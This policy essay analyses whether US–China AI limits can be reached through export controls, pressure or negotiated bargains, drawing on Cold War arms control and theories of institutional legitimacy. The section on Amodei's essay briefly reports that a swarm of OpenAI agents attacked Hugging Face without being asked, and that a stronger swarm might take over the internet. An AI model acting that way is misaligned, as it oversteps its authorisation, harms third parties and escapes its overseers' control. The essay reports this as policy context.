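Many countries fit the first two groups. Mexico and Senegal joined the treaty quickly, with no special inducement. South Korea needed private pressure. In the 1970s, when it planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction, promised to keep American troops in the country, and blocked the sale.

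Verdier tested the model on how quickly 157 countries ratified the treaty. At any given time, a country with a long-standing military rival was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A formal American or Soviet promise of defence made ratification 71 per cent more likely, except in Latin America. Larger and richer countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, took longer. Between 1977 and 1991, when the suppliers were divided, countries ratified at about half the rate of the years before and after.

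The results fit the theory, but the data don't show whether a country that hasn't ratified refused a good offer or never received one. The difference in timing could also have other explanations. Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after the suppliers had tightened their controls, but also after military rule had ended in both countries.

The model's biggest weakness when applied to AI is that the founders in the model are not part of the rivalries they are trying to calm. The United States and China are each other's main rivals, and no stronger state can pay them both to stop. The model also counts the value of each state's disarmament separately, so one holdout doesn't make the other promises worthless. That assumption would be wrong for a halt on AI training, which a single outsider could defeat. The model fits states such as the United Arab Emirates better, because the United States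 and China could offer them separate terms after reaching their own agreement.

### China and the missile exporters

In 1987, the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, agreeing to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China could already build such missiles, having tested an intercontinental one in 1980, but the regime's members wanted to stop it from selling them.

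The United States got several promises from China without offering it membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime. In 1992, China promised to follow the regime's guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions on two Chinese companies. The United States imposed new sanctions in 1993 after concluding that China had sent missile parts to Pakistan, then lifted them when China made a firmer promise in 1994. In 2000, China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Two years later, it published its own list of controlled exports, which closely resembled the regime's.

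China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. The members decide by consensus, and the United States objected that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology. China has never been admitted, so it takes no part in revising the regime's list of controlled items. Members also don't tell it which sales they have refused, so a Chinese company might unknowingly supply a buyer that others had turned away.

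The Nuclear Suppliers Group did admit China in 2004, which allows a rough comparison. China then built several more reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't accept the inspections the group normally requires. China said an earlier agreement covered the reactors. In 2016, it blocked India's application to join the group. Nuclear and missile exports differ, so this is weak evidence of what China would have done inside the missile regime. But membership didn't make China adopt the other members' view of its exports, and it gave China a veto. Wasil and colleagues describe similar complaints about Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

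### Cold War technology denial

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to communist countries through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. It kept lists of restricted weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses, and any member could veto an exception.

CoCom came too late to affect the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949 with help from Soviet spies, and it did not prevent Sputnik. The Soviet government could give a few such projects its best engineers and almost unlimited money.

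Computers were harder, because an economy needs thousands of them and reliable parts for each. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of American computers announced in 1964. By the time the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was selling the System/360's successor. Copying saved design work but kept Soviet engineers several years behind IBM.

CoCom caused only part of this delay. Soviet factories had little reason to satisfy customers, and Soviet planners set aside some promising designs of their own. These problems would have remained even if Western companies had been free to sell. Still, the effort Soviet agencies put into getting forbidden goods suggests the goods were hard to replace.

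Some of those goods got through. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with equipment that could shape submarine propellers very precisely. American officials said this made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find, although the submarines had been getting quieter before the equipment arrived.

Denial was also expensive for the countries that imposed it. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that security controls on exports had cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. Allies resented the strictest rules. Britain abandoned CoCom's special, tougher embargo on China in 1957, and other members followed.

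### China's space station

In April 2011, the US Congress barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China or to host official Chinese visitors. Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote the restriction, worried about espionage and human rights. Congress has since renewed the restriction, with an exception for contacts that NASA certifies as safe.

China's space station programme began long before the 2011 law, though people sometimes present the station as a result of it. In September 1992, Chinese leaders approved a programme that was meant to end in a station. China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003 and launched a small test laboratory five months after the law passed, far too soon for the law to have inspired it. It launched the first part of its permanent station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed the basic structure in late 2022.

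The United States had also kept China out of the International Space Station before 2011. If invited, China might have built a smaller station of its own, or built one later. But there is little sign that it would have dropped the plan, since Chinese leaders wanted the skills and prestige of having their own.

China has used its space station to attract partners. In 2019, it and the United Nations selected nine experiments involving institutions from 17 countries. The United States lost the chance to influence the station's design, and American scientists face extra hurdles in working with Chinese colleagues. But the United States also avoided giving Chinese engineers a close view of its spacecraft. That benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows what the engineers would have learned.

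### Does exclusion cause independent development?

The table gives the main dates and results. "Substitute" means a home-made replacement for what the excluders withheld.

| Case | What the excluders withheld | What the state already had | Time to a substitute | Result for the excluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946–58 | Nuclear material and information | Wartime experience and plans for a reactor | 6 years to an atomic bomb, 11 to a hydrogen bomb | Some delay; a lost chance to end British production |
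| India, 1974–2008 | Reactors and fuel | A tested device | Never fully replaced imported uranium | Slower nuclear power, but no limit on weapons |
| China and the missile regime, since 2004 | A seat | Long-range missiles | Not needed | No Chinese veto, but less say over Chinese exports |
| Soviet Union and CoCom, 1950–94 | Advanced civilian and military goods | An atomic bomb | Seven or eight years to copy one family of computers | A lag in electronics, at a cost to Western trade |
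| China and NASA, since 2011 | Direct cooperation | A plan for a station from 1992 | 11 years to a working station | Secrets better protected; less influence |

In all five cases, the state wanted the capability before others shut it out, and had usually started work on it, so the simple claim that exclusion causes independent development is wrong here. The evidence better supports a narrower claim that exclusion can keep a programme going when the state might have accepted a substitute, as Britain offered to do in 1949, and that it gives engineers a reason to replace parts they would otherwise have bought.

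These cases are famous partly because the excluded states succeeded. South Korea's plan for a plutonium plant gets less attention because the plant was never built. Taiwan gave up a similar plan under American pressure in the 1970s. Both depended on the United States for their defence, so Washington could offer protection as well as threaten to withdraw help. It had no such leverage over the Soviet Union and has none over China.

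Denying technology worked best when the target state needed a lot of something that few countries could supply, such as uranium for Indian power stations or electronics for the Soviet economy. It worked badly against a government's top-priority project. AI resembles both cases, because training and running models for a whole economy takes enormous numbers of chips, but a government could reserve its chips for one military model. If China did this, a shortage might hurt its hospitals and businesses long before it stopped the project that Washington feared.

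Denying a state a seat doesn't slow its programme. It can protect secrets and prevent a rival from vetoing decisions, which is a good reason to keep some bodies small. But the excluded state may start its own body, as China proposes to do with the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the states that excluded it may lose a useful source of warnings.

States that exclude others can avoid some of that loss by allowing contact for a narrow purpose. In early 2021, NASA and its Chinese counterpart both had spacecraft orbiting Mars. NASA used the exception in the 2011 law to exchange orbital data with China so that the spacecraft wouldn't collide.

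## Does outside pressure make a rival more willing to accept limits?

Some supporters of export controls hope that denying China technology will eventually lead to an agreement. They expect Beijing to accept limits on AI once it no longer believes it can catch up. Critics expect a weaker and more frightened China to trust American proposals even less.

### The case for pressure

McGuire wants Washington to hold talks with China only on AI safety, while running a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using AI, and therefore sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. His main evidence is that Chinese officials complained about chip controls at Geneva in 2024.

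McGuire argues that the United States could make China more willing to negotiate by widening the American lead in AI. If Chinese leaders saw a large and growing gap, and regarded American AI as a serious danger to their country, they might accept limits on China in exchange for even modest limits on the United States. He would keep export controls out of the negotiations, so China couldn't win chips by agreeing to safety rules. He rejects both loosening those controls in the hope that China keeps its promises and waiting for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing.

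McGuire estimates that much tighter controls could increase the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. He says AI models, which he calls the most powerful hacking weapons ever created, double in capability every four months. At that rate, an 8-month lead would make American models 4 times as capable as the rival's, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. McGuire doesn't explain how he measures capability, but the size of that difference shows why he calls two years "an eternity" in AI.

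Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026, alongside its estimate of a 12- to 24-month lead. It argued that a close race also makes American AI more dangerous, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It added that the United States has the best chance of engaging China on safety when its lead is large. But it barely explained why Beijing would respond this way, so McGuire's argument from fear is more complete.

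Anthropic would also profit from this policy. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has been promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. In the 2028 that Anthropic hopes for, Chinese AI firms don't compete for customers outside a few autocracies. That would be worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so it helps to compare its figures with other estimates.

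### How large is the lead?

Estimates of the current American lead agree fairly well. McGuire's estimate of eight months matches CAISI's for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI put another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about six months behind. Anthropic says only that American models are at least several months ahead and that such estimates are uncertain.

The larger figures are predictions about what would happen if Chinese companies lost access to American chips and models. One way to check them is to compare the two countries' computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China and that this gave it a lead of one to two years.

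If a tenfold advantage is worth T months, an advantage of R to 1 is worth T × log₁₀R months. The table uses values of T from 12 to 24.

| What the ratio compares | US advantage | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022, from Epoch AI | 7 to 1 | 10 to 20 months |
| Total compute in late 2025, from Astral Codex Ten | 10 to 1 | 12 to 24 months |
| Future compute under stricter controls, from a study that Anthropic cites | 11 to 1 | 12 to 25 months |
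| Compute produced in 2026, from McGuire | 50 to 1 | 20 to 41 months |

The last ratio is much higher because it compares China's own chip production with the computing power of American firms. China also has older chips, smuggled chips and chips it bought legally, so the overall ratio would approach 50 to 1 only after years of very strict controls.

These calculations make a lead of 12 to 24 months look plausible. They also suggest that Chinese companies, which are only about eight months behind, are doing better than their computing power alone would predict. Distillation and rented foreign chips probably explain part of the difference, and the skill of Chinese engineers may explain much of the rest. Tighter controls would not reduce that skill. Anthropic argues that engineers also need chips to run the many experiments it takes to discover more efficient methods. That is probably true,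 but nobody knows how much a shortage of chips would slow them down.

### Why a weaker rival might still refuse

Pressure that widens the leader's lead can make a rival more willing to accept limits, though it doesn't necessarily make an agreement more likely. Suppose a rival has a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100. Racing is worth 40 to it on average, so it refuses a deal worth 30. If pressure cuts its chance to 20 per cent, racing is worth only 20 and it accepts the deal.

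But pressure can also make the deal less attractive. A leader that is far ahead might break the agreement, or use its superior AI to force concessions on trade or territory. If the rival expects this, it may value the deal at only 15. It would then refuse again, because racing is still worth 20.

More generally, let p be the rival's chance of winning, V the prize, D the value of a deal that the leader respects, and k the chance that the leader exploits its position and leaves the rival with nothing. The rival accepts if (1 − k)D is greater than pV. With the numbers above, a rival with a 20 per cent chance of winning accepts as long as k is below one third. It refuses the deal worth 15 because k has risen to one half.

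McGuire could reply that losing the race might leave China much worse off than it is today. Suppose winning is worth 100 to China and losing is worth −20. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20, or 4, so even a deal worth 15 is better. His plan relies on this kind of fear. But a frightened government could also try to protect itself in other ways, such as stealing American models or giving untested AI to its armed forces.

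In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, one country takes steps to defend itself, another sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for ignoring this dilemma in an earlier piece. The essay argues that his hostility toward China makes the danger he describes more likely.

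The dilemma also helps explain Sullivan's remark that Beijing naturally sees a "trap" in American proposals to restrict a capability. Americans may see a shared limit as equal restraint, while Chinese leaders may see it as a way to keep China behind until the United States is strong enough to demand more. Chinese leaders could fully agree with American scientists about the dangers of AI and still refuse the limit because they expect the United States to exploit its lead.

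A rival might also accept limits without pressure if it thought the race was dangerous. Suppose racing carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −150 to the rival. Racing is then worth 40 − 15, or 25, so the rival accepts a deal worth 30 even though it still has a 40 per cent chance of winning.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with a similar result. In one situation, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper's columnist, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The simple calculation above is more favorable to chip controls, because fewer chips reduce p. But both the model and the calculation suggest that showing Chinese leaders convincing evidence of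 danger could achieve some of what McGuire expects from pressure, without giving them a new reason to fear the United States.

### Amodei asks for restrictions and cooperation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

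He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express reports that he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He thought a full pause unlikely.

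Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei's reason, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, is that democracies need a lead "as large as possible" to have room to slow down.

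A longer lead would let the United States slow down for longer. But Amodei wants to delay critical levels of capability by a year or two without sacrificing the American lead. If the United States slowed alone, that delay would use up the whole 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could provide.

The United States can gain this time and keep its lead only if China slows down as well. China could do so because of an agreement or because it lacked chips. For example, if controls cut Chinese progress to 60 per cent of its normal pace, American companies could also work at 60 per cent without losing any of their lead. Amodei's restrictions would therefore be useful if China refused to cooperate, but they might also make a refusal more likely.

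The first Chinese reactions were hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, said that Amodei wanted to exclude China from the global governance of AI.

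That accusation is unfair, because Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". His requests on chips make it harder to dismiss the charge that he wanted to contain China. Chinese readers could reasonably wonder why a country that wanted the largest possible lead would later agree to give up any of it.

These reactions are still weak evidence of how Beijing would answer a formal offer. The essay came from the head of a company, and Trump rejected its call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese officials would also have had reason to criticise the terms publicly even if they were willing to negotiate them privately. The official AI dialogue opened about a week later.

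### A threat that Washington could withdraw

Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) propose a different use of pressure in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They think China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal, and their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up throttling in return for pacing. Restricting chips would be the obvious way to throttle China's AI industry.

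This differs from McGuire's plan because China could end the pressure by agreeing to limits. In the earlier example, the threat reduces racing's value to 20, but the deal is still worth 30 because the pressure stops once both countries accept it. If the United States also limits its own AI, China has less reason to fear that the United States will exploit its lead.

The trade works only if Chinese leaders believe that Washington will keep its side. They know that the United States restored sanctions on Iran while Iran was complying with its nuclear deal. One solution would be to exchange concessions in stages. The United States might license a batch of chips each time inspectors confirmed that China had kept to the limits for another three months. If a president stopped the licences, the inspections would end, and vice versa.

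A threat also works best when the other country still has something to lose. The United States already withholds its best chips, so it would have to threaten to cut off what Chinese companies still get, such as computing power rented abroad or maintenance for foreign chipmaking machines. Or it could offer to loosen existing controls in exchange for limits, which McGuire opposes.

McGuire and Salib mainly disagree about whether China would ever accept second place. McGuire thinks China might if it lost hope of coming first, so he wants the gap to grow. If Salib and Goldstein are right, a wider gap won't produce a lasting agreement unless China can expect to close it. Washington would then have to offer something much harder to defend at home than a few shipments of chips.

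### Agreements and refusals in the Cold War

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

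The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing weapons before any system of control. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan in December, and the plan never took effect.

Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect a trap. They would have had to open their country to foreign inspectors while the United States kept its bombs, and even if it later destroyed them, its scientists would still know how to build more. In August 1945, Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. His scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, days before the UN vote.

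McGuire could say this supports him, because Stalin still expected to catch up. But it also shows how hard it is to remove that expectation, even with a nuclear monopoly. American officials were too confident about their lead. In July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A president who counted on a 24-month lead in AI could make a similar mistake.

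NATO's decision of December 1979 is better evidence that pressure can make a rival more willing to accept limits. The Soviet Union was deploying new SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe. NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles there from 1983, and also offered to negotiate limits on such weapons. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. It returned in 1985, and two years later the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all these missiles.

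Pressure very probably helped, because deploying the missiles gave the United States something to trade. NATO had said from the start that the talks could affect how many missiles it deployed, and the United States later destroyed 846 of its missiles while the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846. This makes the case closer to Salib's plan than to McGuire's, in which China couldn't bargain the chip controls away.

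But the missiles don't fully explain the agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted to reduce both tension with the West and the cost of the arms race. His predecessors had negotiated over the same missiles from 1981 to 1983 without agreement, though the last of them agreed in January 1985 to resume talks. The process also took eight years. If pressure on China began at the end of 2026 and took as long, it would produce an agreement in late 2034, long after even a 24-month lead could have run out.

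In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be cover for a nuclear attack. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war, but the case shows that a country under pressure may misread its rival when a mistake could lead to war.

McGuire uses the Cold War to argue that fear has to come before agreement. He says American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The following year, the two countries set up a hotline and agreed, with Britain, to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

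The Antarctic Treaty is an exception. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed it in December 1959, nearly three years before the Cuban missile crisis. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations at any time. McGuire could reply that the talks concerned a continent, not nuclear arsenals. Even so, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at its Antarctic stations and a ban on nuclear explosions there without first going through a comparable crisis.

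Nobody had to pressure the Soviet Union into the Antarctic Treaty. In 1948, the United States had proposed that eight countries run Antarctica together, leaving the Soviet Union out. The Soviet government answered in 1950 that it wouldn't recognise any arrangement made without it, and President Eisenhower invited it to negotiate in 1958. Agreement was relatively easy because neither country had important weapons in Antarctica, so each gave up little by accepting the treaty's ban on military activity. The closest equivalent in AI would be a ban on something that the rival countries hadn't yet built and didn't need.

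The test ban wasn't entirely a product of the crisis either. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating one since 1958, and all three stopped testing from late that year until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The crisis may have pushed their leaders to finish, but the earlier talks had already settled some of the issues.

The crisis also raises a problem for McGuire's plan. In 1962, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. Many historians think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba partly as a quick but dangerous way to make up for this. The Soviet Union then spent the rest of the decade building more missiles.

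The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, in an agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). By then, the Soviet Union had caught up, at least in numbers. It had about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles in service or under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei offers SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. That model fits awkwardly with his wish for the largest possible lead. Under SALT, each side could also count the other's missiles by satellite, but nobody outside a data centre can yet measure how quickly AI is improving itself.

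### Where the chip controls stand

Washington has both loosened and tightened its chip controls in the past year. On 8 December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia and other American companies could sell some high-end chips to China if they gave the US government 25 per cent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero by August 2026.

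That decision is hard to explain as part of a campaign for AI safety. If chips give Washington leverage over China, it gave up some of that leverage when it partly relaxed the controls in exchange for revenue, and China didn't have to promise anything about its AI.

The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again by covering data centres outside China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. They could do so because American law covered the sale of chips but not their use from another country.

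Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule requires exporters to get a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence before it starts using chips it already owns to supply such a company. A rule on new shipments alone wouldn't cover those chips, because they are already abroad. But American officials would still need to know who the customers were, and a Chinese company could try to hide behind a firm registered elsewhere.

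Members of Congress want to go further, and some hope to add their proposals to the annual defence bill. A November scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips, increased support from both parties, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Bill | What it would do |
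|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences |
| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license the remote use of advanced chips |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, but according to Anthropic, the Senate had not passed it as of May. A House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2.

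Stricter laws would make American threats more believable but could make American promises less so. If a president agreed to license more chips in return for Chinese limits, Congress could try to block the licences under the AI OVERWATCH Act. The president could veto a blocking resolution, but Chinese negotiators would still have to consider whether the next president would do the same. That doubt would suit McGuire, who doesn't want to trade the controls for an agreement, but it would be a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein.

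### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably slowed China's AI industry. Anthropic points out that executives at leading Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as a major constraint, and that one called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". These executives want more chips, so they have a reason to exaggerate. But their complaints fit estimates of Chinese chip production, and Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's.

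Chinese companies have stayed within a year of the best American models despite the controls. Steinfeld (2025), in a law journal article, accepts the goal of slowing China's development but concludes that the controls in many ways fail to achieve it or risk failing. McGuire blames loopholes and expects better results once Washington closes them. That may be right, but Chinese companies have found new ways around the controls before, and stricter rules would probably give them more reason to look for others.

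Some also argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing already wanted to be self-sufficient, since it began its largest chip programmes years before the controls. The controls therefore didn't create that goal, but they may have increased the money and urgency behind it. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company could buy better chips from Nvidia and had little reason to help Huawei improve. Triolo, in *Rethinking the small yard high fence*, takes a middle position, arguing that export controls remain useful but need clearer definitions and thresholds that keep up with the industry.

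There is much less evidence that chip controls make Beijing willing to accept limits than that they slow China's AI. The Chinese complaints at Geneva show that the controls matter to Beijing. McGuire takes the complaints as a sign of bad faith and a reason to keep chips off the agenda. They could just as easily be an opening offer, since a government that keeps asking for chips is also showing what it might accept in a trade. American negotiators could find out by asking what limits China would accept in exchange for chips.

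Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed the American and Chinese governments in spring 2026, is the closest thing to a test of McGuire's argument from fear. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a fully automatic Gatling gun. Official talks resumed soon afterward, so fear of American AI may have helped. But the obvious response to being that far behind is to try to catch up, and China kept building its own models even as it agreed to discuss the risks.

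The rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, yet the meeting went ahead and both presidents spoke warmly. Beijing was willing to keep talking under pressure, but whether pressure would make it accept limits on training is still unknown, because Washington hasn't publicly offered to accept the same limits.

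## Whose participation makes an oversight regime legitimate?

A government that accepts limits on AI only under outside pressure has a reason to drop them when the pressure eases. It may keep them longer if it also thinks they are fair. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that support based on moral reasons may be more stable than support based on self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats are not always credible. Even someone who cares only about preventing disasters therefore has a reason to ask who should help make the rules.

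### Being accepted and deserving acceptance

An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, an AI inspectorate could be widely trusted while secretly ignoring its founders' violations, or it could do honest work that nobody believes.

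Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's right to rule gives others a reason to follow its rules even if they would have written them differently. They compare this to joining a club, whose members have agreed to follow its rules whether or not they like each one. Inspections would depend on this attitude, because they would soon end if Beijing or Washington reconsidered the whole agreement whenever inspectors asked to see an inconvenient building.

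Legitimacy can come from fair procedure or from good results, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called input and output legitimacy. If all 193 members of the United Nations voted on every AI rule but the rules never stopped a dangerous model, the regime would have input legitimacy but little output legitimacy. Two governments that prevented a catastrophe without consulting anyone else would have only output legitimacy.

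Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of legitimacy. The first is the consent of all states, which would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies" because many governments violate their own citizens' rights. The second is the consent of democracies, which is not enough because weak democracies have little choice but to join bodies like the World Trade Organization, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners' interests. The third is worldwide democracy, which requires a global public and global institutions that don't exist.

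They propose a combination of criteria instead. They wrote about international institutions in general, so the questions in the table apply their criteria to AI.

| Criterion | What it requires | A question for an AI regime |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democratic states continue to agree to the institution | Do democracies outside the frontier support it? |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights | Would monitoring lead governments to jail researchers? |
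| Comparative benefit | It achieves more than feasible alternatives | Does it reduce danger more than national rules would? |
| Integrity | Its conduct matches its procedures and goals | Do American and Chinese companies face the same checks? |
| Openness to revision | Outsiders can get information and challenge its goals | Can other governments question its decisions? |

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets, but one that fails a criterion can still deserve support if the alternatives are bad enough. That exception could become very broad for AI, because a government that expects human extinction could use it to excuse almost anything.

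Under this standard, an AI regime could deserve acceptance without China's consent, because China is not a democracy. China's participation matters more for comparative benefit, at least for limits that one state could defeat by refusing to join.

Openness is also harder for AI than for trade. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. In both cases, outsiders can reasonably suspect that something is wrong. But inspectors have good reasons to keep model parameters and security plans secret. An AI regime could publish its procedures, the number of inspections and the results while keeping what inspectors saw confidential.

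### Do states respect rules they helped write?

Supporters of inclusion often argue that governments are more likely to respect rules they helped write. The history of arms control offers only mixed support. The Soviet Union helped draft the ban on biological weapons and violated it from the beginning. China had no part in drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty and denounced it for years, but joined in 1992. Helping to write rules probably makes it easier for a government to accept them in public, but the Soviet case shows that participation can't replace inspections.

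Rules written by one bloc also look like a way to preserve its lead, which is the "trap" that Sullivan thinks Beijing sees in American proposals. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) argues that agreeing to slow down now would limit China just as its advantages, such as rapidly growing electricity supplies, became clearer.

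Chinese state media make a similar complaint about who writes the rules. Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026) argues that Washington prefers a small group that it and its close allies dominate. This fairly describes some American policy, though the United States created a bilateral channel with China two months later.

The Chinese scholars Li and Li (2024) are more open about China's own choices. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, they attribute China's absence from Western-led coalitions to a wish to keep its distance from Western efforts to set global norms. They also conclude that China must not be excluded from setting those norms. If China chose to stay out of the coalitions, their members can't be wholly to blame for its absence, although it may have stayed out because they had already settled the terms.

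Li and Li point to a China-led UN resolution on AI cooperation and capacity building that more than 140 countries supported. China still favours the UN. After the September 2026 summit, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for it to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also described the talks with Washington as a pathway to "global AI for good and for all", though most countries have no part in them. China supports universal participation, but it accepted a private arrangement when Washington offered one.

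### The unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT shows that states will stay for decades in a regime that many of them consider unfair. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, while all other members promise not to acquire any. The others must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but the five choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. Any amendment needs the approval of all five.

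In return, the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They have far fewer warheads now than in the 1980s, but none has given up its arsenal and China's is growing. Indian officials have called the system "nuclear apartheid", and many members share the complaint. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

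The supporters of that ban have nevertheless stayed in the NPT. In 1995, the treaty's members agreed without a vote to extend it indefinitely, although a shorter extension would have let the non-nuclear states threaten not to renew it. The non-nuclear states received new promises on disarmament, including one of a ban on nuclear tests, which has still not taken effect.

Near-universal membership doesn't prove that governments think the treaty is fair. Verdier's study found that some joined because of private rewards or threats. Leaving also makes other countries suspect that a state wants the bomb. But many members have a better reason to stay, because the treaty restrains their neighbours as well as themselves. Egypt, for example, can resent American nuclear weapons and still prefer that Saudi Arabia has none.

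On Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, the NPT does well on comparative benefit but poorly on integrity, because the nuclear powers have not convincingly kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. It is also hard to revise. Its survival suggests that an unequal AI regime could last if other countries gained enough from it.

An arrangement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be harder to reach for AI. Most of the treaty's members gave up a weapon they had no plans to build, but nearly every government wants better AI for its hospitals, businesses and armed forces. If only American and Chinese companies could train large models, other countries would give up something useful and become dependent on the United States and China.

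The halt proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues avoids this inequality, because the same limits would apply to every country, including the United States and China. Those two would still have more power over decisions, as the first members of the Executive Council. This might be easier to defend than the NPT's two classes of members. But the two countries could later relax the limits in ways that suited their own companies, so other states would want some way to challenge their decisions.

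### What a seat gives a repressive government

Critics also object to including China on moral grounds. They fear that a seat in an AI body would make its government look like a responsible guardian of the technology. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang used a computer system to combine personal data and flag people for investigation, some of whom the authorities then detained.

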